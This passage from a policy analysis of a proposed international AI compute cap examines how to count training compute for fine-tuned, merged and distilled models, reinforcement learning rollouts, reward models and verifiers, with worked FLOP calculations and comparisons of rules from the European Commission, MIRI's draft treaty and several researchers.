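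For new models, the simplest rule would add all later training to the parent model's full total. This need not burden ordinary users. The example base model has 3.7×10^23 FLOP left under the cap, enough to train it on another 8.8 trillion tokens, far more than most fine-tuning needs. The large number of fine-tuned models is a good reason to limit paperwork but a weaker reason to leave their compute out of the total, so a treaty could excuse small runs from reporting and still count them if a dispute arose.

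This rule would bar any further training of models already above the cap. For them, a fixed allowance like the one in MIRI's draft works better than a percentage. With 10^23 FLOP, a developer could train the example project's 70-billion-parameter teacher on about 240 billion tokens, which is plenty for most adaptations. However, MIRI's limit applies to each run, so the treaty would have to state that successive runs share one allowance.

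The parent's compute may also be unknown. The Commission's fallback would not help, because assuming a small parent is cautious only under a percentage rule, where it gives a low cut-off. When the parent's total carries forward, the cautious assumption is that it was large. Anyone with a model's weights can count its parameters, but the number of training tokens usually has to come from the developer. Training a 7-billion-parameter model of unknown history might have taken 6.3×10^23 FLOP if the developer used 15 trillion tokens, or 1.26×10^24 if it used 30 trillion. Negotiators could require developers to publish a certified total with the weights of each new model. Older models without reliable records could receive the same fixed allowance as those known to be above the cap.

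### Merged models and double counting

A merged model has several parents, and they often share an ancestor. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 6×10^23 FLOP and makes two copies. It trains one copy on mathematics and the other on computer code, using 10^23 FLOP for each, and then averages their weights. Adding the full history of both branches gives:

(6×10^23 + 10^23) + (6×10^23 + 10^23) = 1.4×10^24

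Counting the shared base only once gives:

6×10^23 + 10^23 + 10^23 = 8×10^23

The first total is 40% over a cap of 10^24 operations, and the second is 20% under it. The second matches the 8×10^23 operations the developer performed, since it trained the base only once.

Erben and colleagues recommend counting the compute for a shared base model once, then adding the compute for each branch's separate training. They apply the same principle when a developer averages checkpoints from a single run. If a developer averaged checkpoints taken at 4, 5 and 6×10^23 FLOP, adding up the compute behind each one would give 1.5×10^24 FLOP, although the whole run used 6×10^23.

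The European Commission's rule on merged weights does not mention merged models that were built from the same base model. The AI Act's threshold refers to the amount of computation used, which suggests counting each operation once. A treaty should state this expressly, because a government that wanted to accuse a rival could otherwise defend a higher total that counts the base model's compute more than once.

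Merging is already part of commercial development. *Command A* (2025), a technical report from the company Cohere, describes teams training separate expert models in different fields, then merging them into one that performs nearly as well as each expert. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, explains that merging works because models fine-tuned from the same base have similar weights. It reports that merged models, without further training, can compete with a single model trained on all the tasks.

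A merged model seems mostly to combine skills that the models it was made from already have. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compared merging five models, each trained by reinforcement learning on a single task, with training one model on all five tasks. Both methods produced models that were good at several tasks. But the merged models mainly inherited the skills of the single-task models, while joint training produced skills that differed more from those of the single-task models.

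Merging can also damage the skills it is meant to combine. In *Harnessing Optimization Dynamics for Curvature-Informed Model Merging* (2025), a coding specialist scored 79% on a programming test, while specialists in other fields scored close to zero. The main difficulty was combining these skills without interference. A model trained jointly on all the fields did considerably better at coding than the specialist, so separate branches do not necessarily get more out of the same kind of training.

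*Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the gains from merging additional branches fall roughly in proportion to one over the number of branches, with most of the improvement coming from the first few. Counting each branch's full history would therefore raise the total by the same large amount each time, while the model improved less and less.

Training each specialist for longer does not always improve the merged model. In *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026) trained specialists for between a quarter and five times the number of steps that gave the best results on held-out data. Simple averaging gave much worse results when the specialists had trained for too long. But methods that discard many of the weight changes before merging worked best with specialists trained well beyond the usual stopping point. The models had at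 most 4 billion parameters, so the pattern may differ for larger ones.

These results make it hard to justify counting the base twice. They might even suggest that counting it once is too strict, and Erben and colleagues propose a more lenient rule for some combinations. If a developer combines existing models into a mixture-of-experts network, which activates only some of its parts for each token, Erben and colleagues would count only the compute of the largest constituent model, because the combination mainly draws on abilities that already exist. Under this rule, ten models of 10^25 FLOP each would count as 10^25 FLOP, not 10^26.

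| Combination | Adding full histories | Counting each operation once | Counting only the largest parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two branches of one base | 1.4×10^24 | 8×10^23 | 7×10^23 |
| Five branches of one base | 3.5×10^24 | 1.1×10^24 | 7×10^23 |
| Two unrelated models of 6×10^23 each | 1.2×10^24 | 1.2×10^24 | 6×10^23 |
| Ten unrelated models of 9×10^23 each | 9×10^24 | 9×10^24 | 9×10^23 |

Counting each operation once is probably the best rule for a cap. It gives the same total whether a developer trains two branches and merges them or trains one model on mathematics and then on code, so neither method has a legal advantage. The rule does overstate the benefit of merging unrelated models. It would prohibit merging two such models of 6×10^23 FLOP each, even if the result was hardly better than either. But developers would lose little, because merging works best when the models share a base.

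Counting only the largest parent model could let developers exceed a cap. Erben and colleagues recognise that a developer could hide compute by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones. They have seen no evidence that developers do this to avoid thresholds, and suggest that regulators reconsider the rule if it happens. But under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, a developer could combine ten models of 9×10^23 FLOP each, declare only 9×10^23 and still have 10^23 left to train the combined network as a whole. If the treaty's parties waited for this to happen before changing the rule, the model would already exist.

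## Distillation and synthetic data: whether the teacher's compute counts

A rule that traces weights back to their origin can link fine-tuned and merged models to the earlier models whose weights they reuse. It misses the teacher's compute in distillation, because the student starts with fresh weights and learns from the teacher's text or predictions. A treaty therefore needs a separate rule for that compute, which can be many times larger than the student's.

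### Learning from text and from probabilities

In the simplest kind of distillation, the student trains on the teacher's text as it would on text written by people.

The other kind uses the teacher's probabilities, often called soft labels. A language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. After "The weather tomorrow will be", a teacher might give "sunny" 50%, "cloudy" 30% and all other tokens 20%. If the text continues with "sunny", a student that sees only the text learns that "sunny" was right. A student that sees the probabilities also learns that "cloudy" was a good second choice. Training adjusts the student to reduce this loss, where *t(v)* is the teacher's probability for token *v* and *s(v)* is the student's:

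loss = −Σ t(v) log s(v)

With text alone, the sum has only one term, for the token that appeared. Probabilities therefore carry more information per token, but a developer normally needs access to the teacher's internal outputs to get them. A developer that can only send questions to another company's chatbot can still train on the text of its answers.

Both kinds take about the same compute per token, because the teacher performs one forward pass whether it writes a token or assigns probabilities to an existing one. But a developer can easily have a teacher label far more text than it would write. Labelling all 15 trillion training tokens with the example project's 70-billion-parameter teacher would take 2.1×10^24 FLOP, more than twice the cap.

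### Which of the three costs each rule counts

Erben and colleagues distinguish between the compute used to train the teacher, to generate data with it, and to train the student on that data. When people write the data, only the student's training uses compute. In the example project, training the teacher takes 6.3×10^24 FLOP, generating a trillion tokens with it takes 1.4×10^23, and training the student on those tokens takes 4.2×10^22. Generating the data takes more compute than training the student on it whenever the teacher has more than three times as many parameters, because each token takes 2 FLOP per parameter to generate and 6 to train on.

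| Rule | Training the teacher | Running the teacher | Training the student | FLOP counted in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | No | Yes, if the data are private | Yes | 1.82×10^23 |
| Erben and colleagues, text | No | No | Yes | 4.2×10^22 |
| Erben and colleagues, probabilities | No, if the teacher is frozen | Yes | Yes | 1.82×10^23 |
| Casper and colleagues, developer's own teacher | Yes | Yes | Yes | 6.48×10^24 |
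| Casper and colleagues, another developer's free open model | No | Yes | Yes | 1.82×10^23 |
| MIRI draft treaty | No | Apparently not | Yes | 4.2×10^22 |

Erben and colleagues list distillation with soft labels among the techniques that count. If the teacher is frozen, meaning that its weights no longer change, they count the compute for running it but not for training it. They would count both models' training only if the two depended on each other and improved together. However, they list distillation among the questions that still need specialised guidance.

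Their distinction between text and probabilities is hard to defend under a cap. They count soft labels on the grounds that these depend on the current state of the model in training and have little value for any other model. That is true when a teacher grades the student's own attempts, but a frozen teacher's probabilities for an ordinary book are the same whoever the student is, so a developer can store and reuse them. Under this rule, the example project would count 1.4×10^23 FLOP more if it used probabilities instead of text, although the teacher uses the same amount of compute.

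Casper and colleagues count all three amounts of compute only when the developer, or a partner in the project, trained the teacher. They exempt open models that a developer gets free from others, because records of the original compute are often unreliable and everyone has access to the same model. To stop developers from releasing a half-finished model just to exclude its compute, they suggest that regulators still count any model the same developer released within, say, the previous six months, though a developer could wait that long.

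The compute for running a rival's closed model is harder to establish, because the buyer knows how many tokens it bought but usually not how large the model is. Casper and colleagues would allow an estimate based on the market price of compute. Erben and colleagues cite a price of about $7 million for 10^25 FLOP. If a company charged $1 per million tokens, a trillion tokens would cost $1 million, which would buy about 1.4×10^24 FLOP. At 10 cents per million tokens, the estimate would be 1.4×10^23. The estimate for the same tokens could therefore exceed the cap or be a seventh of it, depending on the seller's profit margin. A treaty could instead require sellers to certify how many operations each token took. This would also address Erben and colleagues' concern that the rules should treat buyers of synthetic data like companies that generate their own.

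Certification would not help when a developer uses a rival's outputs without permission or without knowing it. It can be hard to tell which has happened, as with Z.ai's GLM-5, which often identifies itself as Anthropic's Claude.

Discarded text can also use up much of the allowance. Under the European Commission's rule, a developer that kept only the best tenth of its teacher's output would have to count ten trillion tokens to train on one trillion. Generating them would take 1.4×10^24 FLOP in the example, which would exceed the cap even before counting the student's own training. Erben and colleagues see the varying share of discarded text as a reason not to count synthetic data at all, since the same sample can take very different amounts of compute to produce. To apply a cap, however, it would be enough to know the total number of tokens generated.

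### Restarting the count

Excluding the teacher's training creates a more serious problem when the teacher is close to the cap. The Commission's exclusion applies whether or not the teacher "coincides with the concerned model", so a developer might distil a model into a new copy of itself and leave most of the original compute out of its total.

Training a 10-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens uses 9×10^23 FLOP, which leaves only a tenth of a 10^24 FLOP cap for improving it. The developer then uses the model to generate 3 trillion tokens and trains a new model of the same size on them. Generating the text takes 6×10^22 FLOP and training on it takes 1.8×10^23, so the new model's total is 2.4×10^23 if the first model's training isn't counted. The developer can now train the new model with another 7.6×10^23 FLOP. This brings the compute used for both models to 1.9×10^24 FLOP, though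 neither exceeds the cap.

The copy would probably be somewhat worse than the original, and the developer would have to use part of its new allowance to make up the difference. The size of that difference and, more broadly, how much training a good teacher can replace are empirical questions.

### How much training a teacher saves

Pistillo and Villalobos collected results from studies published between 2018 and 2024. The most relevant study compared language models trained with and without a teacher. The best distilled models performed as well as those trained without a teacher but used 60% less compute, so each operation used to train them was worth about 2.5 operations of ordinary training.

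They also report that students can be about ten times smaller than their teachers, and base their proposed adjustment on that figure. But the figure compares the student with its teacher, and a counting rule needs to compare the student with an equally good model trained without a teacher, because a small model might have performed fairly well anyway. The examples also vary widely. DistilBERT was 40% smaller than its teacher, TinyBERT was 7.5 times smaller, and MiniMA took 50 times less compute.

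Some of their other evidence comes from reinforcement learning experiments in which a new agent learns from one already trained. In one experiment, the new agent needed 9.58 times fewer steps to match an agent trained from scratch. In another, reusing earlier agents saved a factor of 10 to 15 when the aim was to match the previous agent, but only 2 to 5 when it was to surpass it. If language models behave similarly, a teacher is more useful for matching an existing model than for surpassing it. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that the original experiments were not designed to measure compute savings.

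Savings on a single skill can be much larger. Erben and colleagues note that models once needed about 34 billion parameters to score 80% on a standard set of school mathematics problems. A model with only 125 million parameters later scored 63% after fine-tuning on high-quality synthetic data. DeepSeek-V3 is a more recent and more general case, but outsiders cannot calculate the saving because DeepSeek did not report the compute used for its teacher, DeepSeek-R1.

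These results give good reason to count something for the teacher, but they do not support any particular multiplier. The older models are tiny by current standards, and the compute saved probably depends on the skill being taught, the quality of the teacher and how much of its output the student uses.

### Giving the student its teacher's status

Pistillo and Villalobos' first proposal is to regulate any student whose teacher is above the threshold, however little compute the student used. This would close a gap in the AI Act that Harned describes in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*. A company could train a teacher above 10^25 FLOP, keep it off the European market, and sell a student that falls below the threshold.

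For a law that requires tests and reports, this is a reasonable solution. Under a cap, it would have the same drawback as a recursive count, because it would prohibit every student of an above-cap teacher, however little of the teacher's text the student was trained on. Developers could break the rule by accident, by training on AI-generated text from the web.

The proposal would also not cover teachers trained with compute just below the cap. The developer that restarted its count would still comply, because its first model used only 9×10^23 FLOP.

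### Multiplying the student's compute

The second proposal is to lower the threshold for distilled models in proportion to the compute that distillation saves, up to a factor of ten. At that maximum, the rule is equivalent to multiplying the student's compute by ten. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, a student could then use only 10^23 FLOP, and the restarted model would be illegal.

A multiplier doesn't require knowing how much compute the teacher used. But it treats a student that learned everything from a teacher the same as one that learned very little from one. In the example project, only 1 trillion of the 15 trillion pre-training tokens came from the teacher, yet a tenfold multiplier would raise the whole narrow total from 6.72×10^23 to 6.72×10^24 FLOP, nearly seven times the cap.

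Negotiators could apply the multiplier only to training on the teacher's text. That training would then count as 4.2×10^23 FLOP instead of 4.2×10^22, and the project's total would be 1.05×10^24, just over the cap. With a multiplier of 2.5, based on the 60% saving, the total would be 7.35×10^23, well under the cap. Whether the project was legal would therefore depend on which of two rather old estimates the negotiators chose.

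### Dividing the teacher's cost among its students

A treaty could also divide a teacher's compute among its students, just as cost accounting spreads the cost of a factory machine over everything the machine makes. Suppose ten developers each carry out the example project, using the same trillion tokens. Each uses 7.42×10^23 FLOP on its own model, including rollouts. Training the teacher and generating the text took another 6.44×10^24 FLOP, so each student's share is 6.44×10^23 FLOP.

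| Students | Each student's share | Each student's total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.44×10^24 | 7.18×10^24 |
| 5 | 1.29×10^24 | 2.03×10^24 |
| 10 | 6.44×10^23 | 1.39×10^24 |
| 25 | 2.58×10^23 | just under 10^24 |
| 100 | 6.4×10^22 | 8.06×10^23 |

With ten students, every project is 39% over the cap, but with 25 they all comply, even though each model is the same. The first developer also cannot know its total until the others have finished, so its model might be illegal at first and become legal years later.

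Developers could easily exploit the rule. The ten could train 15 more students with 10 million parameters each, which would be almost useless. Training each on the full trillion tokens would take only 6×10^19 FLOP, and all 15 together would use less than 0.1% of the cap. Negotiators could prevent this by dividing the teacher's compute in proportion to each student's own training compute, but a student's total would still fall whenever someone else trained another large student.

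Dividing the teacher's compute among its students suits a limit on total compute better than a cap on each model, because a student learns just as much from a text when 99 other models have also trained on it.

For teachers trained under the treaty, a simpler rule would count the teacher's training in full toward each student, as with a shared base model in merging. This would prevent developers from using distillation to restart the count, while still leaving room for ordinary product families. A developer could train a teacher with 7×10^23 FLOP and then make several smaller versions, each with up to 3×10^23 FLOP for running the teacher and training the student. The rule would be harsh on developers whose students used only a little of the teacher's text, so negotiators might want an exemption for small amounts. They would have to set the limit low, because a small quantity of good synthetic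 data can greatly improve a particular skill.

### Teachers from before the treaty

Counting all of the teacher's training compute toward each student would not work for the example project, because every student would exceed the cap. Ignoring that compute would let developers transfer an above-cap model's abilities into new models that each have a full compute allowance.

A student that only catches up with a teacher people may already use would be cheaper to run but would not introduce a new level of capability. The problem is that distillation could also give a developer ten times as much compute for building on an old model's abilities, and perhaps for going beyond them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft treaty, limits further training of an old model to 10^23 FLOP per run. A student trained from scratch on the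 old model's outputs is a new model, so its limit is 10^24 FLOP.

The draft's main articles do not mention distillation, but they include "data generation" among the methods used to create frontier models, so the treaty's technical body could leave distillation off its list of approved techniques or allow it only from certain teachers. Developers must also show inspectors all their training data before a monitored run begins. But neither rule applies to training runs below 10^22 FLOP, so developers could use any teacher to train a small student model under that threshold without approval.

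The draft's restrictions on research would probably cover work on much more efficient distillation, because they include methods that greatly reduce the compute needed to train general-purpose systems. They also cover training methods specifically designed to evade the compute limits. A developer using a well-known distillation technique could reasonably argue that neither restriction applied. The draft allows people to keep running old models, and nothing in its main articles clearly prevents them from saving the outputs for training.

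New teachers above the cap could also appear legally, because the technical body may approve training runs above 10^24 FLOP for purposes such as medicine or self-driving vehicles. A treaty should state whether developers can train other models on the exempt models' outputs.

A fixed allowance would probably work best for old teachers, as it would for fine-tuning them. The treaty could allow each new model up to 10^23 FLOP for running above-cap teachers from before the treaty and training on their outputs. Generating text that is later discarded would count toward this allowance. The limit would match the draft's limit on training an old model directly. In the example, each token takes 1.4×10^11 FLOP to generate and 4.2×10^10 to train on, so the allowance would cover about 550 billion tokens. The developer would have to nearly halve its use of teacher text but could still complete the project.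 The compute used under the allowance would also count toward the overall cap.

Inspectors would find this allowance difficult to enforce. The draft leaves groups of up to 16 high-end chips unmonitored, and by its own estimate such a group could perform 10^22 FLOP in about a week. At the same efficiency, it could generate the example's trillion tokens in roughly 100 days. Ten separate groups could finish in ten days and combine the files afterwards, since inference does not need fast connections between them. Inspectors would have a better chance of finding the text when a developer declared its training data. They would need records showing where each large dataset came from, and the treaty could treat undocumented text as the output of an old teacher unless the developer showed otherwise. Text collected from the web before the treaty would need an exemption, since nobody could reconstruct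 its origin.

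## Reinforcement learning: rollouts, reward models and verifiers

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts instead of a teacher's text. The compute required depends mainly on how many attempts the developer generates for each one used in training.

### One update, step by step

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a technical report from the company DeepSeek, gives detailed settings for R1-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning alone on top of the DeepSeek-V3 base model. At each step, R1-Zero made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, or 512 rollouts in all. In mathematics, a program compared each final answer with the correct one and awarded 1 point or 0. The algorithm then converted each score into an "advantage", which shows how an attempt compares with the others at the same question:

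advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. The weight update makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 attempts are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the scores contribute nothing to the update, although the attempts took just as much compute to generate.

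Some developers save compute by updating the weights on only some of the rollouts. The rejected rollouts can still affect the update, because they change the average reward against which the others are compared. In the example, a developer might train on only the four right attempts, but their advantage comes from comparison with the 12 wrong ones. Without those, all four would have an advantage of zero. Erben and colleagues exclude outputs that never feed into a weight update, but that exclusion would not cover rejected rollouts used in the average.

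A model with P parameters uses about 2P operations to generate a token and 6P to learn from it. For each token they read, a reference model adds 2P and a reward model with R parameters adds 2R. Suppose the model makes n attempts at a task, each L tokens long, and learns from k of them. Without a reference or reward model, the task costs:

2P × nL + 6P × kL = 2PL(n + 3k)

The example project generates 5 trillion tokens and trains on 1 trillion of them, equivalent to making five attempts at each task and keeping one. The table varies the number of attempts per task while holding the tasks and the length of each attempt constant.

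| Attempts per task | Generating them | Total if the model learns from one | Generation's share of that total | Total if it learns from all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4×10^22 | 5.6×10^22 | 25% | 5.6×10^22 |
| 5 | 7×10^22 | 1.12×10^23 | 63% | 2.8×10^23 |
| 16 | 2.24×10^23 | 2.66×10^23 | 84% | 9×10^23 |
| 64 | 9×10^23 | 9.4×10^23 | 96% | 3.6×10^24 |

A rule that counted only the learning step would leave out a quarter of the compute if a developer trained on every attempt, and 96% if it trained only on the best of every 64. If the treaty counted all rollouts, as the European Commission's rule probably does, the example project could make at most 13 attempts per task without exceeding the cap of 10^24 FLOP.

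These figures are probably too low for models that work on long tasks. *Introducing Composer 2.5*, a post by Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, mentions rollouts of hundreds of thousands of tokens. Attention takes more compute at that length, and the short formula leaves out part of that compute. A coding model also reads files and error messages as it works, and each token it reads needs a forward pass. A treaty should therefore require developers to log the tokens a model reads during rollouts as well as those it writes.

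### AlphaGo Zero

The most extreme case is AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself. Before each move, it used Monte Carlo tree search to explore many possible continuations and find a better move than the network's first guess. The network then trained on these improved choices. Erben and colleagues estimate that the search took about 5.4×10^13 FLOP per move and learning from the move took about 10^11.

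Learning therefore took only about 0.2% of the compute. If the treaty counted only learning, a developer who trained a model in the same proportions could perform about 5.4×10^26 operations under a cap of 10^24. Erben and colleagues count the search because it depended on the program's current state.

Researchers have since applied the technique to language models. *DeepSearch* (2025) built Monte Carlo tree search into reinforcement learning on mathematics problems and found that this used compute more efficiently than training for more steps. Search is therefore useful even when all of its compute is counted, and exempting that compute from the cap would make search even more attractive.

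### Preference training and the reusability test

The Joint Research Centre study's second case is Tülu 405B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Its developers used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. They collected prompts, generated answers with Tülu and a pool of other models, and used another capable model to grade the answers. They then paired useful answers with less useful ones. A frozen copy of Tülu, the reference model, calculated its probability of writing each answer. Training then shifted Tülu towards the better answers, using those probabilities as a baseline.

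Erben and colleagues divide the by-products according to whether another developer could use them. The prompts, answers, grades and pairs could help train any model, so the compute used to produce them does not count. The reference model's probabilities are useful only for training Tülu, so the compute used to produce them counts. With 150 million tokens and 405 billion parameters, the reference passes and the training together take about 5×10^20 FLOP, roughly 0.001% of the 4×10^25 FLOP used to train the original model. The average test score rose from 58.2 to 61.2.

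Amounts this small hardly matter to a cap, but the same distinction would apply to reinforcement learning, where it would affect much more compute and would not work well.

Tülu generated some of the answers itself. The study classes these answers as reusable data and doesn't count the computation used to generate them, even though they depended on the state of the model, which is one of the study's own reasons for counting a computation. It does count the attempts that a model generates in a reinforcement learning loop. The main difference is that Tülu generated its answers before training began, whereas a model in reinforcement learning keeps generating new attempts as its weights change.

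In practice this difference is one of degree. R1-Zero's training generated 8,192 rollouts at a time and then made 16 updates, so most updates used rollouts from a slightly older version of the model. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor generated rollouts and updated the weights in parallel for an earlier coding model, and the weights could change partway through a rollout. A developer could go further and generate all its rollouts from one frozen version. In the example project, this would remove 7×10^22 FLOP from the count if the treaty treated the rollouts like Tülu's answers. The model would probably learn less from out-of-date rollouts, but the developer might accept that in exchange for more room under the cap.

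Rollouts can also help train other models. DeepSeek used R1-Zero's attempts to prepare training data for R1, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes distilling the reasoning of R1 models into V3. Even AlphaGo Zero's games might have had some value for training other programs, since earlier Go programs had learned from games between human experts.

The reusability test was meant to keep reporting simple under a trigger threshold. Under a cap, inspectors would have to decide whether another developer could have used the same data. Counting all text that a model generates for training, reusable or not, would be easier and would treat Tülu's answers, R1-Zero's attempts and a teacher's private text the same way.

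### Reinforcement learning's share of training compute

In late 2024, reinforcement learning often used too little compute to affect a model's total. DeepSeek-V3 took 2.664 million chip-hours to pre-train and only 5,000 for all its post-training, or about 0.2% of the total. Epoch AI guessed that reasoning training for OpenAI's o1 took less than 10% as much compute as pre-training GPT-4o, its likely base model. Even so, accuracy on a set of difficult science questions rose from 48% to 77%, partly because o1 also spent longer on each answer.

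The next estimate was 20%, for DeepSeek-R1, but DeepSeek's published settings suggest a lower figure. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, with 512 attempts at each. If every attempt had reached the maximum length (32,768 tokens at first and 65,536 for the last 2,200 steps), the total would have been about 210 billion tokens. At 10P per token, including a reference model, that is 2.4% of the compute for pre-training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. The calculation leaves out some of the attention compute and the further stages of training that R1 itself went through, but these would have to multiply the figure several times to bring it near 20%. Estimates can therefore differ by a large factor even for one of the best-documented models.

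In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training, and might soon make up most of total training compute. Kourabi and Patel (2026) reported in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that the leading laboratories were concentrating on reasoning training.

Cursor's models are the clearest examples of training added to a base model taking most of the compute. Digital Applied, a second-hand source, reports that post-training for Composer 1.5 took more compute than pre-training its base model. For Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, Cursor said that additional training and reinforcement learning took 85% of the compute, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*. The rest presumably went into Kimi K2.5, the open model on which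 Cursor built it. If so, the additions took 5.7 times as much compute as the base. A project that added training to the example's base model in the same proportion would use 4.2×10^24 FLOP, more than four times the cap.

The 85% includes further pre-training on code, so reinforcement learning alone accounts for less. Cursor's models are also specialised for coding, and general models may have a different balance. The largest developers publish little, and Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* describes the public data on scaling reinforcement learning as thin. It adds that reinforcement learning has probably become much more efficient since o1.

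A cap might further increase reinforcement learning's share of training compute. Shen and colleagues looked for the best way to divide a fixed compute budget between pre-training and reinforcement learning. For a model of a given size, small budgets were best spent mostly on pre-training, because reinforcement learning works poorly on a weak base model. As the budget grew, the best split moved towards reinforcement learning. If a treaty limited pre-training but exempted rollouts, developers would have even more reason to shift compute to reinforcement learning.

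It is less clear what kind of improvement they would get. In the same experiments, reinforcement learning made larger models more likely to solve a problem on the first attempt, but hardly changed how often at least one of 16 attempts succeeded. This suggests that the models became more reliable at tasks they could already sometimes do. Cursor, however, found that Composer 2 improved on both measures. Either result is a reason to count the compute, since a model that succeeds reliably can do work that an unreliable one cannot.

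### Low utilisation and chip-based counts

Chips do less arithmetic per hour in reinforcement learning than in pre-training. Denain and Wu assume that chips reach 5–20% of their peak speed in reinforcement learning and 15–35% in pre-training. Chips can process all the tokens in a finished passage together when a model learns from it, but they must generate text one token at a time because each token depends on the one before. For each new token, the chips must fetch the model's weights from memory again and do relatively little arithmetic with them. The chips may also have to wait for the longest attempts to finish or for a program to test the answers.

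Low utilisation can distort a count based on chip-hours. In the example project, reinforcement learning takes 1.12×10^23 FLOP. At 10% utilisation, this would take 311,000 chip-hours on chips with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second. If inspectors converted those hours at a standard utilisation of 40%, they would get 4.48×10^23 FLOP, four times the true figure. The project's total under the Commission's rule would rise from 8.82×10^23 to 1.22×10^24 FLOP, so a legal project would appear to exceed the cap.

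A lower rate for reinforcement learning would correct this but would also let developers cheat. A developer could declare 311,000 chip-hours of reinforcement learning, use them for pre-training at 40% utilisation and perform 3.4×10^23 more operations than inspectors credited to it. There is also no established rate. An appendix to Denain and Wu's own analysis gives 1–10%, rather than 5–20%. This is a further reason to use chip-hours only to decide which projects to inspect, and to take the final count from token logs.

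Inspectors may also need records from more than one company. For Composer 2, Cursor updated the weights on its own training cluster while a partner, Fireworks AI, generated the rollouts at sites in the United States and Europe. After each step, Cursor sent out only the changes to the weights, which came to a few gigabytes. An inspector who checked only the training cluster would have missed the rollout generation.

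### Training and running a reward model

DeepSeek used two reward models for R1, one for helpfulness and one for safety. It trained the first on 66,000 pairs of answers, each with at most 8,192 tokens. Since this model had nearly the same design as R1, that training took less than 0.01% of the compute for pre-training V3.

The case for counting the training of reward models and verifiers is that a model can only learn what its scores reward. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI researchers partly credited a "universal verifier" for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. If the compute did not count, a developer could also use 9×10^23 FLOP to train a reward model and still have its full allowance for the model it planned to release. The case against is that a reward model's weights never become part of the final model, and a single score conveys far less information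 than a page of text from a teacher model. The Commission does not count this training.

A treaty could count the compute used to train the reward model, including the compute used to train its base model if the main model doesn't share that base. A reward model made by lightly fine-tuning the project's own base model would then add almost nothing to the total, while a large one trained from scratch would count in full.

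Some algorithms also train a value function, which predicts scores, alongside the main model. The Commission excludes this training too, but Erben and colleagues would count it because the two models develop together. If the value function were as large as the example model, training it on the same trillion tokens would take 4.2×10^22 FLOP. The best argument for excluding it is that doing so is simpler, but that argument is weak when the developer already has the token count.

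Running a reward model can take much more compute than training one. If the example project used its 70-billion-parameter teacher to score all 5 trillion tokens of rollouts, scoring would take 7×10^23 FLOP, ten times as much as generating them and more than all of pre-training. Developers do use large models to help score the outputs of small ones. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) trained models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters to plan trips and used the far larger DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp to convert each plan into a form that software could score.

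Compute used to score a model's attempts during training should count toward the cap, because the scores directly shape the model's updates. If it didn't count, the largest computation in a project could fall outside the cap. The main objection is that counting it would encourage developers to use smaller, less thorough judge models, including for safety. But developers could reduce scoring compute in other ways, as DeepSeek did when its helpfulness model scored only the final summary of each answer. Safety scoring could also draw on a small reserved allowance.

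### Verifiers and simulated environments

A verifier can be an ordinary program instead of a model. DeepSeek's verifiers included programs that matched answers or ran code against tests, and these did not have to be held in the memory of AI chips. In each cluster, Cursor's system for Composer 2 could manage hundreds of thousands of virtual computers, each able to run a full programming environment with a web browser.

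Such tests improve the model just as a reward model does, so a strict reading of "all compute that contributed" would include them. However, a compiler or web browser does mostly integer arithmetic and comparisons, with few floating-point operations to count. California's threshold also covers integer operations, so it might include this work, but the amounts are small. If 100,000 virtual computers each performed 10^10 operations per second for 30 days, they would perform 2.6×10^21 operations, about 0.3% of the example cap. A treaty could therefore exempt ordinary software with little loss. It should define the exemption by the kind of program, not the kind of chip, because a neural network that judges answers does the same job on any processor.

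Simulated environments raise a similar question, and models now help to build them. To train Composer 2.5, Cursor had an AI agent remove features from working software, and Composer then had to restore them. Cursor also selected and created harder tasks as the model improved. Epoch AI reports that Kimi K2's developers used models to generate tools, tasks and scoring guides.

Tasks written by a model are a form of synthetic data, and the Commission counts the compute used to generate synthetic data when the data are private. A developer could argue that a finished environment is like a textbook, which anyone can use and whose production nobody counts, but it would be inconsistent to count a model's written exercises and exempt the interactive ones. The ordinary software that runs an environment could remain exempt, along with tasks written by people. A simulator that performed heavy floating-point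 work on AI chips would be a harder case. Exempting it would follow the distinction between models and other software, but inspectors would then have to confirm what the chips were running.

### A reward model shared by several projects

Suppose a developer trains a reward model with 10^23 FLOP and uses it in ten projects. If all of that compute counted toward each project, it would use 10% of each project's allowance. Dividing it equally among the projects would reduce this to 1%, but developers could exploit that rule as easily as one that divides a teacher model's compute among its students. Counting none of it would treat the reward model as general equipment, like a programming tool.

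When several projects share a reward model, a cap on individual models should count the compute used to train it in full toward each model trained with it, as with a shared teacher. The compute used to run the reward model is easier to assign, because each pass scores a rollout from one project. If the reward model was trained before the treaty, the compute used to run it may be the only part a developer can document.

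## Compute used after release: inference and continued learning

A cap on training compute does not limit the compute used to run a model after its release. Users can often get a better answer by letting a model work longer on a question, without changing its weights. Developers can also keep training a model after release, and existing texts disagree about whether that training still counts.

### How more inference improves answers

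*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) distinguishes sequential from parallel scaling. In sequential scaling, the model writes a longer chain of reasoning, so later steps can build on earlier ones. In parallel scaling, it makes many separate attempts, and a person or program chooses among them or takes the most common answer. With either method, each tenfold increase in compute tends to raise accuracy by about the same number of percentage points.

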